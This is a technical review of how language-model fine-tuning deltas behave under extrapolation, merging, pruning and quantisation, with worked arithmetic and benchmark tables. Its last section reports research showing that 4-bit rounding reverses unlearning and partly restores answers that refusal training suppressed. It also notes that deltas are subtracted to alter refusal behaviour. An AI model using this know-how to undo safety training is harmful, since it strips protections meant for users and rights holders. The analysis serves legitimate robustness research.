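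When extrapolated from 50 steps to 1,000, all three models did worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the largest fell far below its own base model. This contradicts the abstract, which mentions "continued improvement" for this extrapolation. Observing more steps doesn't always help. With 125 observed steps, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 85.6 at step 1,000, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.9.

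Wei and colleagues also cite the shape of the path as evidence that the direction is meaningful, but a random walk in a space with this many dimensions has a similar shape. In one matrix, the leading direction accounted for 81% of the variation covered by the first five, and for most matrices the line fitted with an R² above 0.98. A random walk gives about 84% and 0.96 on these measures. The success of the extrapolated models is much better evidence. With 75 observed steps, the smallest model's predicted accuracy rose from 67.8% at step 100 to 71.6% at step 500, and enlarging a random change would not produce that gain.

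Researchers disagree about how straight the path is. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the leading direction evolves non-linearly, and it trains a separate predictor to follow the curve. Its checkpoints come from LoRA training, which may explain part of the difference. In the RELEX tests, a small neural network did about as well as a straight line, while a cubic curve failed completely beyond the observed steps.

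Moving in a single direction may also harm a model in ways that accuracy on one attempt doesn't measure. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) measures how much of the change to the output weights lies in its largest singular direction. Models trained with methods that emphasized failed answers learned quickly, but their change was concentrated in that one direction. They then stopped improving and solved fewer problems when given 100 attempts. Methods that balanced successes and failures spread the change over more directions or switched direction during training.

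### Adding deltas from different models

With two fine-tunes of the same base, a developer can scale each delta separately and add both:

W_merged = W_base + αΔW_A + βΔW_B.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this approach, called task arithmetic, in 2022. They called the deltas "task vectors" and proposed adding them to combine skills and subtracting one to remove a skill. Subtracting a delta means giving it a negative scale, as in W_base − ΔW. This exactly undoes an earlier addition of the same delta, but if a model learned the skill in a different training run, the delta won't match the changes that run made. Developers have also added and subtracted deltas to change how models respond to harmful requests.

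At full strength, the merged layer adds ΔW_A x + ΔW_B x to the base layer's output. On an input from task A, the second term is interference. Suppose that delta A has the first row of the example used throughout, (3, −1, 2, −2), and that delta B has a different row:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta A | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Delta B | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
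| Sign step of TIES | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), delta A adds 8 and delta B adds 0, so their sum adds 8 and skill A is intact. On (1, 1, −1, −1), delta B adds 6 and delta A adds another 2, so the sum adds 8 instead of 6 and the output is too large.

TIES, a method that Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to reduce interference by resolving sign conflicts. It drops the smallest entries of each delta, gives each position the sign with the larger total, and averages only the entries with that sign. The last row of the table shows the result without dropping any entries. On the two inputs above, this version adds 4 and 4, the same as a plain average of the two deltas. The signs differ at inputs 2 and 3, but this didn't harm skill A in the sum. So a sign conflict between two entries is a poor guide to interference, which depends on the whole sum.

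Developers also apply DARE to each delta before merging. With two deltas and a drop rate of 0.9, both entries survive in only 1% of positions, so direct conflicts become rare. But DARE preserves each delta's expected effect on every input, so it leaves the expected interference unchanged and only adds random noise. DARE followed by averaging should therefore perform about as well as plain averaging.

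### Why RLVR models merge badly

Since RLVR changes few of a model's stored weights, its deltas might seem easy to combine. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found the opposite. They merged pairs of fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the results with the two original models, or parents:

| Model | RLVR pair, GSM8K | RLVR pair, MATH | SFT pair, GSM8K | SFT pair, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
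| Base model | 85.97 | 71.48 | 85.97 | 71.48 |
| First parent | 87.33 | 72.54 | 86.80 | 71.52 |
| Second parent | 90.82 | 80.06 | 86.17 | 45.54 |
| Plain average | 82.41 | 63.02 | 94.16 | 71.92 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.69 | 54.28 | 92.03 | 71.26 |
| TIES | 74.90 | 55.04 | 90.90 | 71.14 |
| DARE and averaging | 83.16 | 63.42 | 95.45 | 72.34 |

All the merged RLVR models did worse than the base model on both tests, and so did merges of two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter RLVR models. The merged SFT models beat both parents on GSM8K and roughly matched the better one on MATH. Adding DARE to plain averaging made little difference, as expected. The contrast between SFT and RLVR was weaker in 1.5-billion-parameter models, where merged SFT models scored 4 to 14 points below their parents' average on MATH.

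Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the directions of the deltas. In the layers they compared, deltas from two RLVR runs were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to zero). This is compatible with the finding in *The Path Not Taken* that RLVR runs tend to change the same positions, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

The paper's counts for the 7-billion-parameter pair in the table show this. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%. If the two sets of changed weights were unrelated, they would overlap on 3.3% of the model's weights, but they overlapped on 11.5%. The runs moved 49% of these shared weights in opposite directions, about as many as expected by chance. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine similarity would be only about 0.02. As in the earlier comparisons, bf16 rounding may account for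 some of the overlap.

Orthogonality alone is a weak explanation for the failure. Any two unrelated deltas of this size would be nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal deltas don't cancel each other. Averaging halves each of them, whereas it would preserve any part they shared. This halving could explain why averaging loses much of what the model learned from RLVR, but not why the result is worse than the base model.

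Some of the other pairs also count against this explanation. A mathematics model and a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters disagreed in sign at only 10% of the positions that both had changed. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine similarity would be about 0.56, far from orthogonal. Yet the parents solved 33% and 37% of the HumanEval programming problems, while the models merged with standard methods solved only 10% to 16%. In a second pair, the two models moved only 0.56% of all weights in opposite directions, which suggests that one may have been trained from the other. The model merged by task arithmetic still scored below both parents on GSM8K and MATH.

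The test set-up may explain part of the measured loss of ability. The programming model solved 57% of the MATH problems but only 5% of those in GSM8K, which are much easier. It probably gave many of its GSM8K answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read. If merging also disturbs the format or length of answers, the scores will exaggerate the loss. Among the smaller models, two pairs merged by plain averaging have the same scores as each other on both tests, which is probably a copying error.

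Wu and colleagues offer a second explanation based on the models' internal activations. They reduced the activations on GSM8K prompts to two dimensions and estimated how densely they filled each region. The merged SFT model's activations were in a region that its parents also used, while the merged RLVR model's were between denser regions, in an area that a measure of curvature classified as unstable. However, one of the RLVR parents was also in an unstable area by this measure and still worked normally.

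The researchers developed SAR-Merging to improve the merges. Where two deltas have opposite signs, it keeps the entry from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight, as measured on a small set of validation problems. It then drops and rescales some of the smaller entries that only one model changed. For the RLVR pair in the table, the merged model scored 86.59 on GSM8K and 70.78 on MATH. These scores were much higher than those from the standard methods, but the MATH score was still slightly below the base model's and more than 9 points below the better parent's.

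Plain averaging halves each parent's delta and adds half of the other's, so the loss could come from either change. Testing each parent with only its own delta at half strength would show how much comes from the halving. The extrapolation studies suggest that the loss from halving would be small, since early RLVR checkpoints already do better than the base model.

### Separate skills and separate weights

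Two added deltas can both keep their effects even if the model doesn't store the two skills in different places. Each delta only has to contribute little on the other task's inputs. In the small example, delta B changes every weight that delta A changes and still adds nothing on A's input.

The merges of larger models show the same thing. The two 7-billion-parameter SFT models changed 97% and 78% of their weights, so at least 75% of the weights must have changed in both, and their merge did well. The RLVR pair had only 11.5% in common and merged badly. We therefore can't tell whether two skills can be added from how many weights their deltas share.

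A successful merge is evidence that the effects of two changes are compatible, at the scales and on the tests used. If both parents learned the same subject, as the two mathematics models did, their deltas may partly duplicate each other, so the merge is weaker evidence that separate skills can be combined. A failed merge may mean that the skills depend on the same internal computations, but the scales could also be wrong, or small errors in many layers could add up until the model no longer finishes its answers properly.

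## Mathematical explanations of why edited deltas work

There are two main mathematical accounts of why a model can still work after its delta is edited. One calculates how the edit changes the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The other treats the model's outputs as nearly linear in its weights, so that scaling a delta scales its effect and adding deltas adds their effects.

### The change in loss along an edit

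Tang and colleagues developed the account based on loss. Let E be the edit, meaning the edited weights minus the fine-tuned weights. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If the weights move gradually from W_post to W_post + E, the total change in loss is

L(W_post + E) − L(W_post) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L(W_post + tE), E⟩ dt.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the gradient and the edit entry by entry and adding up the products. To compute the integral, the researchers average over C evenly spaced points on the path (a Riemann sum):

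(1/C) Σ ⟨∇L(W_post + (c/C)E), E⟩, for c = 0, 1, …, C−1.

They used C = 5, so they took the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way to the edited ones.

DARE changes a dropped entry Δ by −Δ and a kept entry by Δ · p/(1−p). At any point on the path, let S be the sum of delta times gradient over all entries. If the random choice of entries is independent of these products, the dropped entries contribute about −pS. The kept entries contribute about (1−p)S · p/(1−p), which is pS, so the two cancel. Tang and colleagues conclude that DARE leaves the loss about the same on any dataset.

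For other edits there is no such cancellation:

| Edit | E | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| DARE | −Δ or Δ · p/(1−p), at random | About zero |
| One-bit delta | (α − \|Δ\|) · sign(Δ) | Not necessarily zero |
| Truncation | Minus the discarded SVD pieces | Not necessarily zero |
| Magnitude pruning | Minus the smallest entries | Not necessarily zero |
| Extrapolation | βΔ | Negative while the loss still falls along the delta |

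In a one-bit delta, the differences α − |Δ| sum to zero because α is the mean magnitude. But the formula multiplies each difference by a sign and a gradient before summing, and the result is zero only if those factors are unrelated to the magnitudes. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the Riemann sum was above zero for both the one-bit delta and truncation, which is consistent with their lower scores.

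To study extrapolation, Tang and colleagues used the DPO loss of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. As β grew, the sum fell below zero and then rose above it. DPO training had therefore stopped before reaching the lowest loss along the direction in which it moved the weights, which fits the gains from ExPO.

These measurements support the theory less than they seem to. The integral equals the change in loss for any smooth loss and any edit, so a positive sum means only that the edited model has a higher loss, which one could find out by running the model. The explanation has to come from the claim that the products cancel.

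### Flipping signs

The sign-flipping experiment mentioned at the start of this report extends DARE. Tang and colleagues multiplied a random share p of the entries by a number k and the rest by (1−kp)/(1−p). Ordinary DARE has k = 0, and a negative k flips signs. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed close to its original scores as long as k and kp were small, for example below 0.5.

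The noise follows from the same calculation as for DARE. The variance of a layer's output is proportional to

(1−k)² · p/(1−p).

With k = −1, which reverses an entry without changing its size:

| Share of signs flipped | Multiplier for the other entries | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 1.86 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |

DARE's noise factor is 9 at a drop rate of 0.9, so even flipping half of the delta's signs adds less noise than this pruning, which many models tolerate.

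The sign-flipping result is compatible with the success of BitDelta, which keeps the signs and discards nearly everything else, because the experiment's rescaling depends on knowing which signs are wrong. When half of them are wrong, the entries with correct signs are made three times as large as the others to compensate. A one-bit delta has only one magnitude, so it can't compensate this way. Flipping a random 10% of its signs would reduce its average effect to 80%, which a larger α could correct, but flipping 50% would reduce the average effect to zero, which no α could correct. A one-bit delta therefore needs most of its signs to be right, although no particular sign is essential.

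### Why an average of zero is not enough

Suppose fine-tuning moved a single weight w from 0 to 3, and the loss is (w − 3)². At p = 0.5, DARE sets the weight to either 0 or 6. The average is 3, as intended, but the loss is 9 in both cases.

The cancellation argument fails here because the random choice of entries is unrelated to the gradient only at the start of the path. After that, the gradient depends on the edit. The gradient is zero at w = 3, negative on the way to 0 and positive on the way to 6. Its product with the edit is therefore positive in both directions, so the losses add up instead of cancelling. The five-point sum is 7.2 whichever way the weight moves.

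For many weights, the expected change in loss under DARE is approximately

½ · p/(1−p) · Σ hᵢΔᵢ²,

where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for weight i, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Near a minimum the slopes are close to zero and the curvatures are not negative, so this second-order term dominates. A single pruning can also miss the average, which adds an error that may raise or lower the loss.

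Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive a similar result for quantising all of a model's weights. Their measure is perplexity, which rises with the next-token loss. If t is the size of a layer's error relative to its weights, the expected perplexity increases by about

Σ aₗtₗ²,

with one term for each layer l. The constants aₗ don't depend on the compression method. The theorem requires small errors and roughly equal sensitivity among the weights of a layer. It also requires either a model at a local minimum or errors that average to zero. Its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B were accurate at 3 to 8 bits per weight.

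DARE's errors average to zero, so the theorem can give a rough idea of how much damage to expect. The average entry of WizardMath-7B's delta is about 4% of a typical weight. The table compares the resulting error with that of an ideal quantiser for normally distributed weights, and adds the GSM8K scores that Deng and colleagues measured:

| Share of delta dropped | Squared error relative to the weights | Similar to quantising the whole model to | GSM8K |
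|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | — | 54.9 |
| 95% | 3% | 3 bits | 47.1 |
| 99% | 16% | Less than 2 bits | 0 |

The model starts to degrade at about the point where quantisation becomes risky, and it fails where the error is well outside the range in which the theorem worked. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that a second-order formula can be unreliable at very low bit-widths and even rank methods in the wrong order. Large deltas may cause the same problem, which would explain why pruning damaged Shiromani's distilled R1 model more than the loss-based formula predicted.

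A model's loss can rise moderately with little change in its benchmark scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores on tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. This flat region was wider in larger models, which fits the finding that they tolerate higher drop rates. Measures based on the models' probabilities changed smoothly, with no flat region. An unchanged GSM8K score after DARE is therefore weak evidence that the loss stayed the same.

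### Edits chosen by the gradient

Tang and colleagues tested their explanation on GSM8K by choosing the entries in three ways. They multiplied one group by k and the other by (1−kp)/(1−p), and formed the groups at random, by the sign of the delta entry, or by the sign of the entry times its gradient:

| Groups formed by | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.3 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
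| Random choice | 76.35 | 75.89 | 76.19 | 75.89 | 75.36 | 75.59 |
| Sign of delta | 74.15 | 75.36 | 76.04 | 75.59 | 74.91 | 74.83 |
| Sign of delta times gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.76 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the two groups are equally large, the second multiplier is 2 − k, and every entry changes by |1−k| times its own size in all three versions, which differ only in the directions of the changes. At k = 0.9, the whole edit is a tenth as large as the delta, while DARE's edit at a drop rate of 0.9 is typically three times as large. The much smaller edit did far more damage because its billions of tiny changes were all aligned with the gradient.

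Chen and colleagues found the same contrast without using a delta. They searched for the direction in which a model's performance falls fastest. Even the smallest step they tested in that direction destroyed the model's abilities, while random steps of the same length could leave them intact.

For k below 1, the gradient-based edit moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss, so the collapse is expected. For k above 1, it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, at least at the start of the path. The first-order formula therefore predicts an improvement, but accuracy fell to almost zero. The step was probably so large that it passed the minimum and the loss rose again, which is another second-order effect.

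The experiments support the claim that an edit does little harm if it is small enough and its errors are unrelated to the gradient. Tang and colleagues make a broader claim, that randomness in the products of delta and gradient is a "necessary and sufficient" condition for maintaining performance. Randomness isn't sufficient, because DARE at 99% is fully random and still reduced WizardMath-7B's score to zero. It isn't necessary, because extrapolation enlarges every product by the same factor and can improve a model.

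### The linear view of fine-tuning

The other account concerns the model's outputs, such as its score for one possible next token, and starts from the base weights. If f(x; W) is the output for input x, the first-order expansion is

f(x; W_base + ΔW) ≈ f(x; W_base) + ⟨∇f(x; W_base), ΔW⟩.

In this linear approximation, each weight change has a fixed effect on the output for a given input, regardless of the other weight changes. If the approximation is accurate, doubling a delta doubles its effect on the output, and adding two deltas adds their effects. DARE would also preserve the average output of the whole network, not just of each layer.

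The loss can be curved even when the outputs are linear. In the example above, the output could be w itself, which is linear, while the loss (w − 3)² is curved. So DARE's noise would harm even an exactly linear model.

A network of two layers with one weight each shows why the linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes. Its output for an input of 1 is the product of the two weights. Starting from (1, 1), a delta of (0.1, 0.1) gives 1.21, compared with a linear prediction of 1.2. A delta of (1, 1) gives 4, compared with a prediction of 3. The error is the product of the changes in the two layers, so it is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

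### Tests on a small language model

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the linear view on RoBERTa-base with 14 classification tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. They first replaced fine-tuning with a method that uses only the gradients of the pretrained model. It compares two inputs x and x′ through

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; W_base), ∇f(x′; W_base)⟩,

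known as the neural tangent kernel. This number shows how strongly a small training step on x′ would change the output for x. By the paper's count, the kernel method reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks.

That shows that a linear model can solve these tasks, but not that fine-tuning behaves like one. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the real deltas into the linear formula and checked whether the kernel had changed during training. Fine-tuning passed both checks consistently on 8 tasks. The criteria were fairly lenient, since the linear version had to recover only half of the gain from fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they chose these thresholds by hand.

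The results depended on the prompt. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, and a good prompt turns classification into the same task, for example by having the model complete "It was …" with "great" or "terrible". With 16 examples per class, the kernel method scored 88.3% on a sentiment task, close to fine-tuning's 89.0%. On a task that sorts questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. The paper proves that with a suitable prompt, fine-tuning becomes linear as the network grows infinitely wide, because the pretrained model already does the task so well that it hardly needs to change.

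The kernel view also offers an explanation of why LoRA works. One of LoRA's two matrices starts with random values, so early training uses a random projection of the full gradient. If the rank is high enough, this projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and therefore the kernel. The explanation applies only where ordinary fine-tuning is nearly linear.

### Adding deltas in image models

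Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, asked whether linearity explains why adding deltas works. They fine-tuned versions of CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and added the eight deltas, either to the real model or to its linear approximation:

| Average accuracy over eight tasks | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
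| Deltas added to the real model | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Same deltas added to the linear approximation | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Deltas trained in the linear approximation and added to it | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

The linear approximation kept only 38 to 52% of the gain, so linearity can't fully explain why addition works in these models. Whether a result near 50% supports the linear view depends on the threshold. The largest model would barely meet the standard that Malladi and colleagues applied to single tasks.

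Training in the linear approximation from the start produced deltas that worked better both when combined and when subtracted. Subtracting a task's delta from the smallest model lowered its accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 10.9% with linear fine-tuning. Both methods reduced other abilities by similar amounts.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that addition requires weight disentanglement instead of linearity. On inputs from task i, a model with all the deltas added should behave as if it had only delta i:

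f(x; W_base + Σ αₜΔₜ) = f(x; W_base + αᵢΔᵢ).

The merged model should behave like the base model on inputs from none of the tasks. The example deltas from the merging section show how this property differs from linearity. A single matrix is exactly linear, so the deltas' effects add exactly. The deltas still interfere, because delta A adds 2 on B's input, although delta B adds nothing on A's input.

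Disentanglement is useful to measure but explains little by itself, because the condition is equivalent to the definition of successful task arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges. The more informative finding is that disentanglement was present in pretrained CLIP models and absent in randomly initialised ones, so pretraining seems to create it. It was also strongest near the base weights and weakened when the researchers multiplied the deltas by more than 1. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) still treats disentanglement as the key property and looks for ways to train deltas that have more of it.

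### Added deltas as joint training

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) gives a different reason why addition can work. After one step of plain gradient descent on a whole dataset, the delta is exactly −η∇L(W_base), where η is the learning rate. Adding the deltas for tasks A and B to the base weights therefore gives the same result as one step of training on both tasks together.

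The two procedures separate at the second step, because task A's own run computes its next gradient without having taken B's step. After two steps, the difference is about

η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A),

where g is a task's gradient at the base weights and H is the curvature of its loss. The gap is small if a step for one task hardly changes the gradient of the other. In image classifiers, the gradients from the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those from the first pass. Merging models after only one pass worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

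The exact result doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which takes many steps on small batches in each pass and usually uses Adam. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't strictly apply to Adam, and their experiments included no language models.

### Linearity in large language models

Theorists still use the linear view for large language models, usually with extra assumptions. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) bases a training method on this view. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned network is close to linear around its pretrained weights if the network is wide enough.

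*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) notes that linearity is not automatic and encourages it with a penalty of (λ/2)‖W − W_base‖² for moving the weights away from the base. The paper proves an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and a linear one, but the bound grows with training time, so it doesn't guarantee a close match over a long run. The proof also uses squared error, whereas language models normally train with a different loss. In the paper's experiments with LoRA, too strong a penalty made the fine-tuned model worse.

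Weights follow nearly straight paths over time in RLVR runs, but the outputs can still curve. The outputs that Wang and colleagues measured also changed almost linearly, which suggests that they are nearly linear in the weights along that one direction. Small changes don't explain the straight paths, because even weights that had moved by more than 5% followed them closely. The paper also proves that the training gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start. This proof assumes that the model is nearly linear, so it can't be used as evidence that it is. Some models collapse under long extrapolation, which shows that any linear range has limits.

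Merging is a harder test. If outputs are linear in the weights, then averaging two fine-tuned models gives

f(x; W_base + ½ΔW_A + ½ΔW_B) = ½f(x; W_base + ΔW_A) + ½f(x; W_base + ΔW_B).

If the linear approximation held, the merged model's score for each token would be the average of its parents' scores, and averaging the scores of two good models usually works well. Wu and colleagues found that the average of two SFT models beat both parents on GSM8K, as this predicts, but the average of two RLVR models did worse than the base model. RLVR deltas are usually smaller than SFT deltas, so the approximation should have been more accurate for them. Unless the test set-up greatly exaggerated the loss, either the outputs do not change nearly linearly between the two RLVR models' weights, or small deviations build up over the hundreds of tokens in a long solution.

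## How altering the delta affects refusal, unlearning and misalignment

Most of the compression and merging experiments described so far tested skills such as mathematics and programming. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests or forget private text, and a careless fine-tune can make a model behave badly in general. The deltas behind these changes are often tiny or low in rank. Such deltas can still change behaviour substantially, but their small size or low rank can make the changes easy to undo.

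### Unlearning undone by quantisation

Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as a copyrighted book or someone's personal details, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the knowledge stays lost after ordinary 4-bit quantisation, which rounds the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the delta.

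One of their tests starts with a model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels and on pages from a fan wiki. The aim is to make it forget the novels but keep what it learned from the wiki. The researchers tried two unlearning methods, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that treats that text as a rejected answer. On their own, both methods also destroyed the model's knowledge of the wiki. To protect that knowledge, the researchers combined each method with either further training on the wiki pages or a KL penalty on the model's predictions for those pages.

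In the table, "novels" measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and "wiki" measures how well it answers questions about the wiki pages:

| Model | Novels, unrounded | Novels, 4 bits | Wiki, unrounded | Wiki, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Trained on the wiki only | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, wiki training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
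| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, wiki training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

After rounding, three of the four unlearned models could again reproduce much of the novels. The two models with a KL penalty also regained the wiki knowledge they had lost, and ended up very close to the rounded original. Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the damage from unlearning, as expected if it had removed most of the delta's effect.

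Unlearning was about as effective in models rounded to 8 bits as in unrounded ones. In a second test, on BBC news articles, two 4-bit methods more advanced than simple rounding gave nearly the same results as it did.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models with safeguards retained an average of 21% of the knowledge before rounding and 83% after. In their example, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the share rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% is the model's score after rounding, 75.6, divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Dividing by the unrounded original's 99.8 would give 76%.

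The choice of comparison also explains why a later paper gives lower figures. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles. These percentages match the 2024 scores for reproducing the articles, divided by the unrounded original model's score. Dividing by the rounded original's score gives 92% instead of 54%, and is fairer because rounding makes even the original model lose some of the text.

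The scores before rounding are less certain, because another table in the 2024 paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty. The 4-bit score is the same in both tables.

Rounding can also weaken a trained refusal. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I do not know" to questions about certain famous people. Higher scores mean that the model revealed more:

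| Type of prompt | Original | After refusal training | After training and 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 85.9 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 76.4 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Questions designed to get around the refusal | 77.7 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

Rounding reversed 43% of the training's effect on ordinary questions and 75% on questions designed to get around the training. The true shares are probably higher, since the original model would also score lower in 4 bits. The fill-in-the-blank scores suggest that training left most of the facts in the model and mainly stopped it from giving them in answer to questions.

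### What rounding does to a small shift

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the size of the rounding step. In the simplest 4-bit format, the step for a block of weights is

s = max|w| / 8,

and all weights within half a step of a permitted value round to that value. At 8 bits, the step is 16 times finer. Unlearning uses low learning rates and penalties that keep the weights close to their old values. Most weights therefore round to the same value before and after unlearning, and the two rounded models are nearly identical.

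Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured these changes in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters after gradient ascent on the news articles. 83% of the stored weights did not change at all, and the average change over all weights was only 0.00003. More than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

The last figure comes from a single step of 0.268 for the whole model. A typical weight is between 0.01 and 0.02, so with a step that large, nearly every weight would round to one of two values and the model would stop working. Practical 4-bit formats set a separate step for each block of weights.

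A rough calculation, which is not from either paper, shows why the share of unchanged values can mislead. Suppose the largest weight in a block is about 0.074, so the step is 0.0093, and fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.0005. If the weights are spread evenly within the steps, the chance that this shift carries a weight across a rounding boundary is 0.0005/0.0093, or 5.4%. But a weight that crosses moves by the full 0.0093. The average shift after rounding is therefore

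0.054 × 0.0093 ≈ 0.0005,

the same as before. About 95% of the rounded values haven't changed, yet the delta's average effect is intact.

Rounding the weights thus does the same to a small delta as random pruning with DARE. For a shift of δ, the matching drop rate is p = 1 − δ/s, and DARE's noise factor p/(1−p) becomes s/δ − 1. In the unlearned Llama 2 model, the average change was about 0.000175 among the 17% of weights that changed at all, which gives the following comparison:

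| Delta | Format | Rounded values that change | Matching drop rate | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, shift of 0.0005 | 4 bits | 5.4% | 94.6% | 18 |
| Unlearning, shift of 0.000175 | 8 bits | 30% | 70% | 2 |
| Unlearning, shift of 0.000175 | 4 bits | 1.9% | 98.1% | 52 |

The percentages for unlearning apply only to the weights that had changed before rounding. The estimate fits the finding that unlearning persists when weights are rounded to 8 bits but often fails at 4 bits. Rounding noise at 4 bits is large compared with the unlearning delta but small compared with the weights, so the model behaves like it did before unlearning instead of breaking down.

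### Why most fine-tunes survive

Most fine-tunes have larger deltas than unlearning does, which partly explains why they survive 4-bit rounding better. WizardMath-7B's average entry is 0.0004, and the newer models in the *D-QRELO* tests average 0.002 to 0.004. With a shift of 0.002, the noise factor at 4 bits is only about 4. Large deltas therefore survive quantisation of the whole model easily, although they are hard to compress separately. RLVR deltas can be as small as unlearning deltas, so by this estimate 4-bit rounding would weaken some of them too.

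But noise doesn't fully explain the result. If rounding preserves the average shift, it should make the forgetting less reliable, not restore the original behaviour as fully as it did in these tests.

The average shift may not survive rounding if the changed weights aren't spread evenly within the steps. As described earlier, bf16 records small changes more easily in small weights. With a step of 0.0093, every weight between about −0.0046 and 0.0046 rounds to zero. A weight of 0.001 that moves by 0.000175 still rounds to zero, so its shift is lost. If unlearning mostly changed weights like this one, rounding would remove much of the delta instead of adding noise to it. Counting the changed weights by size would show whether most of them are this small.

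Wang and colleagues propose a different cause. They plotted the losses around an unlearned model along two random directions in weight space. The forgetting loss, which is low when the model has forgotten the news articles, rose steeply in every direction, while the loss on the articles it was meant to keep was much flatter. They argue that rounding pushes the model out of the narrow region where it forgets the articles, but not out of the wide region where it retains its other knowledge. Rounding with a step of 0.0093 typically moves each weight by about 0.0027, which is 15 times the average shift in the weights that unlearning changed.

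This would also explain why ordinary fine-tunes are more robust. Chen and colleagues found that scores on standard skills stay level until random noise reaches a certain strength. But the plots show only one case and two directions.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could round the original model to 4 bits and then add the unlearning delta in full precision. If the resulting model can't produce the unlearned information, rounding the unlearned model must have lost the delta. If it can, the unlearning depends on the exact weights the delta was trained on.

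### Attempts to make unlearning last

The obvious remedy is a larger delta. Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, which raises the learning rate tenfold but updates only the parts of the model with the strongest gradients on the text to be forgotten. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) trains the unlearning delta as a LoRA, with a learning rate 10 to 70 times the one Zhang and colleagues used for ordinary unlearning, and adds it to the weights before rounding. Wang and colleagues instead round the most sensitive rows of weights during training, so the model learns to forget despite the rounding.

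These are results for gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter test. The Llama 2 rows come from the LoRA study and the ICLM rows from the other two:

| Model and method | Novels, unrounded | Novels, 4 bits | Wiki, unrounded | Wiki, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLM 7B, original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| ICLM 7B, ordinary unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| ICLM 7B, SURE | 16.6 | 16.4 | 46.5 | 35.5 |
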